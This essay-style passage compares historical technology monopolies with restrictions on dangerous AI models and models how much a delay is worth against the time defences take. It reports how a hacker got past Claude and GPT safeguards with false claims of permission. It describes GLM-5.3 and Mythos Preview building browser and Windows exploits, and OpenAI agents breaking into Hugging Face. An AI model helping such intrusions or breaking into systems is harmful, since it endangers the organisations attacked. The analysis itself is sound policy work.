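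People close to the Manhattan Project disagreed about how long the Soviets would need to build an atomic bomb. In the autumn of 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led American scientific research during the war, thought the Soviets could do it in three or four years, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, expected them to need twenty. In September 1945, Patterson's *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs* gave Truman estimates from the project's scientists, industrialists and officers that ranged from four to twenty years.

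| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected first Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | Autumn 1944 | 1947 to 1948 | 1 to 2 years too early |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest | At least 2 years too late |
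| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 | Almost 4 years too late |

Bush and Conant's estimate of three or four years was almost exactly right if they were counting from the end of the war, when Stalin ordered an all-out effort.

Groves relied on the people who had built the American plants, whose estimates Houghton (2014) describes in *(W)Archives*. An official at the chemical company DuPont thought the Soviets would not live long enough to build such a plant, even with the blueprints. An executive at Union Carbide expected them to need at least ten years for one method of enriching uranium. But DuPont's president estimated at least four or five years for a plutonium plant, assuming the Soviets had the basic plans. Soviet spies had obtained a lot of information about the American programme, and the first Soviet bomb used plutonium. A follower needs only one method to work, so the shortest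 estimate deserved the most weight. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee that heard the industrialists put the American lead in production at three to ten years, a better range than Groves's.

Groves told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that November that a country working in secret would need 15 to 20 years to build an atomic bomb, or 5 to 7 with help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland. He agreed with the chairman that this was a guess, and added that the true figure might be 40 to 50. He also distinguished leading at the frontier from having sole possession of a fixed capability. He said that staying a few steps ahead would not help the United States if its rivals were close behind and had enough bombs.

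In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Gordin examines forecasts of when the Soviets would build an atomic bomb. He finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer, less accurate estimates. Unlike most people, Groves knew that an American-led trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. He was right that shortages of uranium and heavy industry would slow the Soviets, but he did not account for Stalin's ability to take factories from occupied countries and impose the cost on a poor population. Gordin argues that the physicists came closer partly by luck, mainly because physics was the one part of the work that state terror could not speed up.

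The CIA's forecasts got worse as it studied the question. In October 1946 it expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and by July 1948 it had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) shows that the agency had good evidence of faster progress. A source at a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was in producing uranium metal, and it was enough for up to 60 tons of metal a month. The Soviets were already mining usable ore in the Urals, but the analysts did not know this. They believed the Soviets lacked the ore for a programme of that size, so they concluded that the programme was going badly. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, a CIA paper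 still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date (Burr 2009).

A government that restricts a rival's chips could repeat this mistake by trusting its estimate of the rival's compute more than the test scores of the rival's models.

Forecasters also meant different things by "having the bomb". Gordin notes that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1949, and that few specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The CIA's date was therefore about right as a forecast of a Soviet arsenal.

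The next American monopoly, on the hydrogen bomb, was shorter, though its length also depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first American test, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. But that weapon used a more limited design, and the Soviets first tested a two-stage bomb like the American one in November 1955, three years after the Americans.

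### Kennedy's fear of twenty-five nuclear states

Later forecasters made the opposite mistake and overestimated how fast nuclear weapons would spread. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Gard (2012), in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, adds that Kennedy later raised the possible number for the 1970s to 25. By the end of 1975, only two more countries, China and India, had tested a bomb, and Israel had probably built some without an acknowledged test. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* counts nine nuclear-armed states at the start of 2026.

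Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, largely credits governments for the small number of nuclear states today. The Kennedy administration negotiated a partial ban on nuclear tests and promised to keep Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons, and the Johnson administration followed with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to prevent, so the number may have stayed small because his warning worked. It is hard to say how much the treaties contributed, because bombs were also expensive and many countries that could have built them had a nuclear-armed ally protecting them.

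The two nuclear forecasts concern different periods. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, but a small group of states has kept it from everyone else for eight decades. If AI followed this pattern, one developer's exclusive lead would be short and the period before general access would be very long. But an open-weight model with similar exploit-building ability followed Claude Mythos Preview in less than five months.

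### Encryption

Encryption is a closer parallel to AI because it is software. In public-key encryption, anyone can use a published key to lock a message, but only the holder of a separate private key can unlock it. James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ realised in 1970 that this was possible. Two of his colleagues then found practical methods, Clifford Cocks in 1973 and Malcolm Williamson in 1974.

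GCHQ kept all this secret until 1997, long after American academics had independently made and published the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the equivalent of Williamson's method in 1976. In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA, which is essentially the same as Cocks's method. GCHQ's monopoly on each method lasted between two and four years, and ended without a leak or even a hint that anyone had already succeeded.

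Other secrets in the same field lasted longer. IBM researchers knew by 1974 of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and kept it quiet after discussions with the US National Security Agency. Academics did not publish it until about 1990. How long a mathematical secret lasts probably depends on how many capable people are looking for it, so the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 seem unlikely to stay secret for sixteen years.

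After RSA became public, the US government could still restrict exports of products that used strong encryption. Limiting its spread was easier at first because the computers ordinary people could afford were too slow to use RSA comfortably until about the early 1990s. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that brought strong encryption to home computers, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet.

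For several years, American companies could generally export only software with weak encryption keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a researcher in France found one in eight days by trying the possibilities on ordinary networked computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken 2^88 times as long. Foreign customers did not want the weak version, and American software companies lobbied against the rules. The US government gave up most of the controls in January 2000.

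The controls slowed commercial products for more than twenty years after the method became public, but for the last nine of those years anyone who wanted strong encryption could download it. They were politically easier to abandon than limits on a weapon would be, because encryption mostly protects its users. Fewer people openly defend access to a capability like exploit building, although many defend access to the programming ability behind it.

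### Cotton mills

Britain tried to keep its textile industry to itself by banning the emigration of skilled workers from 1718 and the export of cotton machinery from 1774. Richard Arkwright built the first successful water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. In the early 1780s, the German merchant Johann Gottfried Brügelmann obtained a machine and skilled help from England and set up a mill he named Cromford near Düsseldorf.

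The American merchant Moses Brown bought spinning machines modelled on Arkwright's but could not make them work properly. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English mill, sailed to America in 1789, carrying no drawings and hiding his trade from the authorities. By the end of 1790 he had built working machines for Brown's firm in Rhode Island.

Britain's monopoly lasted about 13 years against Germany and 19 against the United States. Parliament allowed skilled workers to emigrate in 1824 but did not repeal the ban on exporting machinery until 1843, more than fifty years after Slater got around it. British firms remained the world's largest cotton producers throughout this period, despite losing the monopoly.

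### Skills that plans leave out

Brown had the machines but needed Slater's experience to make good ones. Sociologists call such experience tacit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, gives Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition of it as knowledge that hasn't been, and perhaps can't be, put into words or symbols, so documents alone can't pass it on. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is an everyday example. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that bomb design depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, later generations would have to partly reinvent nuclear weapons.

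The main evidence in Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* is how long it took to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of it. Soviet designers tried to build an exact copy, with Stalin's full support, and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, although several British scientists had worked on the original. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that making plutonium in a country ruined by war also took an enormous effort, so the Soviet case can't show how much of the delay came from missing skills.

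An American case separates the two causes better. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis describes how the United States founded a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952. Its staff had access to all the documents of the first laboratory, Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the bomb. But Livermore was trying new designs and materials, which would have made failure more likely even for experienced people.

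In the 1960s, however, Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They had a credible design within three years, but they did not have to produce plutonium or build anything, which is where most practical skill is needed. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably does not stop it.

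Training a leading AI model also takes experience that papers leave out, and engineers carry it with them when they change employers. The need for this tacit knowledge slows a company that trains its own model, but it barely slows someone who downloads finished weights, because the weights already contain the results of that experience. Dennis describes a similar change in a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands", but later anyone could buy a machine that did the work. Publishing an AI model's weights removes the need for experience in the same way, but within a day.

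### A machine that only one company sells

The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light with a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The machines make this light by hitting tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin with a laser every second, and they rely on critical parts from specialised suppliers, including mirrors that few other companies could make. Chipmakers began mass production with these machines around 2019, after decades of research, so the commercial monopoly has lasted about seven years.

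The science is public and rivals can see that the machine works, but that isn't enough to build one. ASML's Japanese competitors dropped out during development. The market has only a few customers, so a newcomer would have to spend billions with little chance of selling enough machines to recover the money. China has a stronger reason to try, because the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell the machines there. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype, which produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. If China succeeds, experienced workers will have helped end this monopoly, as Slater helped end Britain's.

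### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2 was an early test of restricted access to a language model. The company announced the model on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November. OpenAI reported then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

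Two computer science graduates had already published a model the same size as GPT-2 in August, six months after the announcement. They estimated that training it took about $50,000 in cloud computing, roughly what Andrej Karpathy estimates OpenAI paid to train the original. OpenAI had described how GPT-2 worked and what kind of text it had learned from, so replicating it mostly meant following that description.

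Open-weight models took much longer to match GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020 and offered only through an interface. Meta shared a model of the same size, OPT-175B, with approved researchers in May 2022. Two months later, an international group of researchers published BLOOM, which anyone could download. BLOOM did worse than GPT-3 on many English tests, so by a stricter standard the first match might be Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. The open-weight lag was 23, 26 or 33 months, depending on which model counts as a match.

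Cost explains much of the difference from GPT-2. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train, about a hundred times as much as GPT-2, and few organisations with that much money wanted to give their model away. But the lag has since shrunk to about 14 months for GPT-4 and around four months on average in early 2026, even though training costs have risen much higher. The number of well-funded companies willing to publish their weights seems to have mattered more than the cost of a training run.

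### Forecasts and outcomes

| Monopoly | Forecast | Actual duration | What ended or preserved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, United States alone | 3–4 years (Bush and Conant) to 20 (Groves) | 4 years | Stalin's crash programme, with help from spies |
| Nuclear weapons, small group of states | 15–25 nuclear states in the 1970s (Kennedy) | Still only nine states in 2026 | Scarce material, alliances and treaties |
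| Public-key encryption, GCHQ alone | None known | 2–4 years for each method | Independent rediscovery |
| Strong encryption, US export controls | None known | About 14 years until free private use, 23 until the controls largely ended | Cheap computers and the internet |
| Water-powered cotton spinning, Britain | None known, though the bans had no end date | About 13 years (Germany) and 19 (United States) | Smuggled machines and skilled emigrants |
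| EUV lithography, ASML | None known | About 7 years so far | Specialised suppliers, accumulated skill and few customers |
| GPT-2, OpenAI | None firm; OpenAI knew that others could copy it | 6 months | Cheap training and a published method |
| GPT-3, OpenAI | None known | 23–33 months until an open-weight match | Organisations willing to pay for training and share the result |

Most forecasters expected the American atomic monopoly to last longer than it did. In June 2026, Anthropic forecast when other companies would have models like Mythos Preview, and it may also have overestimated how long that would take.

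### Which of these causes apply to AI

Followers benefit from knowing that something is possible. Steury calls this advantage "incalculable" for the Soviets, and Groves told the Senate that the hard choices between methods mattered less once everyone knew that the Americans had succeeded. An AI developer gives its rivals the same advantage when it announces what a restricted model can do. The only way to avoid this is to keep the capability secret, which is nearly impossible if dozens of partners are using the model to repair software. GCHQ's experience suggests that even secrecy might not gain much time in a field where many others are working on the same problem.

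Espionage shortened the atomic monopoly by a year or two, according to Burr. Without it, the monopoly would have lasted five or six years, so spies cut it by between a fifth and a third. Espionage would shorten an AI restriction much more. Fuchs gave the Soviets a bomb design, but they still had to build an industry to make the plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only computers to run it.

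Control of scarce materials and machines has preserved monopolies better than secrecy has. Limits on uranium supply and enrichment helped keep the number of nuclear states small, and ASML's EUV machines are still out of reach for companies with far more money than most countries spend on research. The nearest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, which are scarce partly because so few factories have EUV machines. But as Helen Toner has noted, the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same from year to year, while the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability keeps falling. A chip shortage therefore delays followers but does not hold them back permanently.

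The biggest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI is much easier to copy. Each new nuclear state has had to obtain its own material and build its own bombs, which takes years and is hard to hide. A company can make an AI capability available to everyone by publishing a model's weights, as Zimmermann did with encryption when he released PGP. AI therefore resembles nuclear weapons or EUV while a company is trying to train a model, and encryption once somebody has released one. Even then, a large model needs hardware that PGP didn't, which can preserve the third period of exclusivity for a while.

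### Why these cases give no rate

Averaging the durations in the table or counting how many of the monopolies failed would be a mistake, because people mostly remember monopolies that collapsed or forecasts that were badly wrong. Suppose that half of all technological monopolies last, but historians write about 90% of the ones that collapse and only 20% of the ones that last. For every 100 monopolies, readers would find 45 collapses and 10 survivals, and would conclude that 82% fail.

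Some successful monopolies are also missing because they depend on secrecy. If GCHQ had never revealed its work, outsiders would not know that public-key encryption had once been a British secret, and intelligence agencies may hold other discoveries that academics have not yet made. For an ongoing monopoly, like ASML's, the duration so far is a minimum. The cases are not independent, since two rows concern OpenAI models and the two nuclear rows involve many of the same governments.

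Measurements of recent AI models are much better than the older cases for estimating how many months a new restriction will last, because they cover the same kind of technology and many of the same companies. The older cases are more useful for finding factors that an estimate has left out, such as a rival government willing to spend whatever it takes, a second method that nobody took seriously, or a skilled employee who leaves.

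## What a delay is worth

Few people who write about dangerous AI models expect restrictions on them to last forever. The disagreement is about how hard governments should work to prolong the restrictions, and whether that effort would do more good if it went into defences. The answer depends largely on how long each defence takes to build.

### The case for control and the case for resilience

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for keeping the most dangerous models away from terrorists and small pariah states. They expect AI to help such groups make biological weapons or attack power grids, and think these groups are too unpredictable to be deterred by threats of retaliation. They also think attackers have the advantage in both fields, because an attacker needs only one flaw that a power grid's defenders have missed, and an engineered virus would spread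 faster than anyone could develop a treatment. Their rule is that everyone should have technologies that favour defenders, while governments should limit those that favour attackers and could do catastrophic harm.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments license advanced chips and track each one, perhaps with firmware that disables a chip moved to an unauthorized country. Developers would secure their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, put safeguards on closed models and check customers' identities. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to keep weights from a superpower. They worry more about publication, and suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist.

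Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that such attacks are a real danger but thinks control is the wrong main goal, because terrorists need only a fixed level of capability, and the cost of reaching it keeps falling. Limits on chips can reduce the number of groups able to train a frontier model. But running GLM-5.3 now takes about eight processors, and Toner calls chip limits useless for stopping someone from stacking that many in a basement.

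Toner instead proposes making the most of the adaptation buffer, the period between when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and when that capability is widely available. Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting the danger earlier or by delaying the spread. Toner therefore supports some delay, including the usual practice of keeping new frontier models closed at first.

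The April 2025 version of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues calls nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and says it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner reads them as wanting to stop the spread of dangerous capabilities indefinitely, but their position is closer to Toner's than her title suggests. They differ mainly over how much control to accept in exchange for more time.

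In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to "extraordinary" measures, which restrict people before any harm has appeared, burden companies that would not cause it, and bypass normal lawmaking. Governments could at least partly enforce such measures against nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, they argue, so controls gain a few months at most and governments would have to keep adding more. They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them. For example, governments could help hospitals, schools and power companies test their systems with AI, and reward experts who report flaws in them.

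Their main precedent is software that searches for flaws automatically. Such tools have found flaws better than people for years, and anyone can download them, yet defenders gained more because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because those tools mostly found flaws and an attacker still needed the skill to exploit them, whereas GLM-5.3 can often find and exploit them. The claim that AI has no bottleneck also applies more to running a published model than to training a new one, which a chip shortage can still delay.

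Uren goes further in the *Lawfare* essay that called the debate over Mythos moot, and describes attempts to keep dangerous models from bad actors as "an unwinnable battle". He cites a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, despite being careless enough to edit his CV on a server he was attacking from. The hacker told the models that he had permission, and they flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. This is good evidence that safeguards on a model on general sale can fail against someone with a plausible story, but not evidence about Mythos Preview, which the hacker could not buy.

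### A simple model of exposure

Suppose that, once the first model has a dangerous capability, it takes *D* months for the capability to become available to everyone without safeguards, and *T* months to put an adequate defence in place. Society is then exposed for *T* − *D* months, or not at all if *D* is larger.

Five months is a reasonable value for *D* in hacking. The restriction on Mythos Preview lasted slightly less than that, and AISI and Epoch AI estimate the open-weight lag in hacking at four to seven months. Chip controls and defences against distillation might together achieve a delay of eight or nine months next year, a little short of doubling *D* to ten.

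*T* varies far more. Developers take about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and many programs then update themselves. Some users take much longer to update. To protect them, Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

Covid-19 is the best precedent for how long a vaccine would take. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine almost eleven months later. Gene-synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check their customers and refuse to supply dangerous sequences, depends more on rules than on new technology. President Biden's executive order on AI called for such rules in October 2023, and they were due to apply to buyers with federal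 research money from April 2025, 18 months later. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them, so 18 months is an optimistic estimate for putting such rules in place.

Old industrial systems are the slowest to fix. Hendrycks and colleagues report that software in critical infrastructure sometimes stays unpatched for years or decades, because the system has to run without interruption, the supplier has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. The table uses assumed times of ten years to replace these systems and six months for the slowest users to install a patch.

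| Defence | *T* | Exposure if *D* is 5 months | Exposure if *D* is 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that installs itself | Half a month | None | None |
| The same patch, slowest users | 6 months | 1 month | None |
| First vaccine, at the speed of covid-19 | 11 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| Gene-synthesis screening | 18 months | 13 months | 8 months |
| Replacing old industrial systems | 10 years | 115 months | 110 months |

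Doubling *D* doesn't reduce exposure for the patch that installs itself, because that patch is ready long before the capability spreads. In each of the last three rows, it removes five months of exposure, which is 83% of the total for the vaccine, 38% for screening and only 4% for industrial systems.

Whether the absolute or the relative saving matters more depends on the harm. If criminals regularly break into old industrial systems and each attack does moderate damage, preventing five months of attacks is worthwhile even if nearly ten years remain. If a single attack would be a catastrophe, the chance of getting through the whole period without one matters most. Suppose each month of exposure carries a 5% risk of at least one catastrophe. Doubling *D* then cuts the risk over the whole period from 26% to 5% in the vaccine row and from 49% to 34% in the screening row, but only from 99.7%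 to 99.6% for industrial systems.

The vaccine row is too optimistic for an engineered virus. Scientists can't start on a specific vaccine until they know the virus, so the eleven months may begin only with the outbreak, however long the restriction lasted. Earlier preparations have to be more general. Toner suggests developing vaccines that protect against many related viruses, building factories that can expand production quickly, stocking protective equipment and improving disease monitoring.

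The estimate in the industrial row is too pessimistic if a measure faster than replacement would be enough. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to look for such measures. It traces harm from AI through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restrictions act on the first two steps, while adaptation assumes the capability will spread and acts on the other three, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against it or remedying its effects.

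For attacks on infrastructure, their examples of avoidance include agreements to prosecute attackers across borders. Their defences include AI-assisted security and networks for sharing warnings, and their remedies include spare capacity and plans for rapid repair. A water company that needs ten years to replace its control system might disconnect it from the internet in a few weeks and train staff to run the pumps by hand in a few months. These measures protect less than a new system would, but they could shorten *T* enough for five extra months to make a real difference.

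### When the work starts, and how much arrives at once

Protection also builds up gradually. If the number of vulnerable computers halves every two months, 18% are still vulnerable after five months and 3% after ten. If it halves every three years, the figures are 91% and 82%. The second five months of a delay therefore protect a smaller share of computers than the first five, unless repairs are very slow.

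The model also assumes that defenders start work on the first day, with access to the tools they need. If they start three months late, exposure grows by three months, as if the capability had spread three months sooner. An early forecast reduces exposure by letting defenders start sooner, which is why Toner counts forecasting as a way to lengthen the buffer. For industrial systems, preparing two years before the first dangerous model appears would reduce exposure far more than any plausible extension of *D*.

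Nobody can measure *T* well yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts to build resilience as uneven and largely untested, and the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) is an early attempt to define what a country should measure. Better figures would help with decisions about publishing weights because, as Tse and colleagues point out, whether a model's risk is acceptable depends on how resilient society is when the model comes out. A developer who takes this seriously would hold weights back until the most important repairs had reached users, rather than for a fixed period, such as Z.ai's two weeks, set regardless of how the repairs are going.

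Several dangers may also arrive close together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between important new capabilities with the time needed to respond to each. Suppose a new capability appears every four months and one team needs six months to build each defence. With *D* at five months, society is exposed to the first capability for one month, the second for three and the third for five, and the backlog keeps growing. Doubling *D* removes exposure to the first three, but society is still exposed to the fourth for two months and the fifth for four. A second team would end the backlog permanently.

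Danger does not always grow when responding to one advance takes longer than the interval before the next, since existing safeguards may already cover some new capabilities and some advances are small. But Toner is pessimistic about a period in which several new threats, economic disruption and a geopolitical crisis all come within a few years.

### Fixes that show attackers the flaw

Repairs can also help attackers. Developers of open-source software usually publish the corrected code before the updated program reaches users. An attacker can compare it with the old code, find the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. The time between publication and the update is called the patch gap.

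GLM-5.3 used this gap to break into six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Ament and colleagues gave the model only what was public when each version came out, between 17 September and 26 October, and up to 48 hours per version. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Anyone who visited the resulting web page in the targeted version of Firefox could lose files and saved passwords without clicking on anything.

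A published fix alone was not enough for a successful attack on the most recent versions. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 used a memory flaw it had found through an upcoming fix to read and change data inside the browser, but other protections kept it from the files. The model worked out why its attempts were crashing, dropped the ones that failed and added further stages. All the attacks on the latest versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so future attacks of this kind should be harder.

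In the exposure model, publishing a fix starts a new period for which *D* is 12 to 48 hours. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a published fix waits a full week for the next update, users are exposed for 5 to 6.5 days, and those who update late are exposed for longer.

Keeping source code secret gives limited protection. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model built eight complete exploits that took full control of the system. It also built eight exploits from 18 patches for Firefox, whose source code is public.

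A restriction is therefore worth more than it is in the basic model. While only closed models could do this work cheaply, developers could publish fixes with less risk that an unskilled attacker would use them. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to ship them faster. This is easier for browser developers than for volunteers whose code other developers copy into their own programs.

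People who repair software disagree about how the contest between attackers and defenders will end. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* predicts that defenders can win "decisively", where the industry used to aim only at making attacks too expensive for most people. Mozilla has some grounds for confidence because it found and fixed hundreds of Firefox flaws with Mythos Preview, but it can also send an update to about 200 million users. For most organisations, the software developer jyn seems closer to the truth in arguing that finding and fixing flaws has become much easier and that the hard part left is getting the fixes installed.

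### What restriction costs

Restricting a model can delay defenders' repairs as well as the spread of a dangerous capability, because defenders need the model too. Suppose a restriction delays the spread by five months but also keeps a hospital's software supplier from using the model, so the supplier's repairs take six months longer. The hospital is then exposed for one month longer than it would be without the restriction.

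Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, expects this effect to dominate in computer security because defenders outnumber attackers, have more processors and can check software before they release it. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation without AI, so defenders have more to gain from AI. Saxe also expects attackers to avoid closed models, where specialists watch for abuse, and concludes that developers should sell their models' best hacking abilities widely and monitor how customers use them.

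This argument is strong for skilled attackers but weaker for people like the hacker in Uren's essay, who had little skill and relied on two closed models. Many defenders are also slow to use the tools they have. A small hospital with no security staff gains little from access to Mythos Preview, although it may gain a lot if its suppliers have access.

Bianco (2026) warns in *The safety penalty* that restrictive models also slow down security teams during an attack, while the attackers use models with no such limits. Bianco writes for Talos, Cisco's security research group, and Cisco sells products to these teams. But Hugging Face had exactly this problem after OpenAI's agents broke in. Verifying defenders before an emergency would avoid much of this delay.

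Restriction also concentrates power. A developer that chooses 200 partners decides whose systems get repaired first. If the government takes over that choice, it gains a say in which models companies may release and what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that such powers would grow with each new technology, but two of their own examples ended with narrower restrictions. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of an American bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online, but Congress eventually passed a much narrower version. The government also gave up most of its controls on encryption, though only after they had done harm for years.

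Finally, a restriction can make people feel safer than they are. A company that knows access to a dangerous model is restricted may put off replacing its old software, which wastes part of the delay. Kapoor and Narayanan compare relying on control to living behind a dam. A single discovery that makes training much cheaper could end that control, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared.

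They admit that their alternative, resilience, requires legislatures, agencies, companies and local governments to act together, and they consider the US government bad at that kind of work. If they are right, *T* will be long for non-technological reasons, and a few extra months from a measure that one agency can carry out will be worth more.

### Dangers without an adequate defence

In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell prefer measures that act on harm directly to limits on a capability, because those limits also block its good uses. They think such limits are most justified when misuse would do exceptional harm, other measures would not be enough on their own, and access can be restricted without affecting many legitimate users.

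Biological weapons fit the first two conditions better than hacking does. A company can restore a hacked system from a backup, but an engineered virus copies itself, and many natural viruses still have no cure decades after their discovery. If no adequate defence exists, *T* is infinite and society is exposed from the day the capability spreads. A delay then only postpones the danger. If even one person would release such a virus, the safest policy is to keep the capability from spreading for as long as possible. This is the strongest case for long-term restriction, and it doesn't depend on how well defenders would use a few months.

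One argument against keeping a restriction in place is that it would have to become more intrusive every year, because cheaper training brings the capability within reach of many more organisations. Bernardi and colleagues cite a count showing that, within about four years of GPT-3's release, 29 organisations had produced 56 models trained with more compute than GPT-3. They expect that controls on a fixed capability could one day have to cover individual citizens, which they call impractical and undesirable. Toner imagines a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land is a suspect, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

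This reply is convincing against a permanent ban but much less so against one lasting a few years. At first, only a handful of companies can train such a model, and a rule against publishing its weights affects few other people. The rule becomes harder to enforce and justify as training gets cheaper. It also has to bind Chinese developers, so it would need Beijing's agreement.

Controls on physical materials can last longer than restrictions on AI models, because a model cannot make a virus without materials. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Screening DNA orders restricts access to one of these, the materials, at a few suppliers, without restricting AI models. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan all recommend it, and Hendrycks and colleagues use it as a template for their own safeguards. Screening doesn't get harder as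 AI training gets cheaper, but it would get harder if small DNA printers became common in ordinary laboratories and their makers did not build in the same checks.
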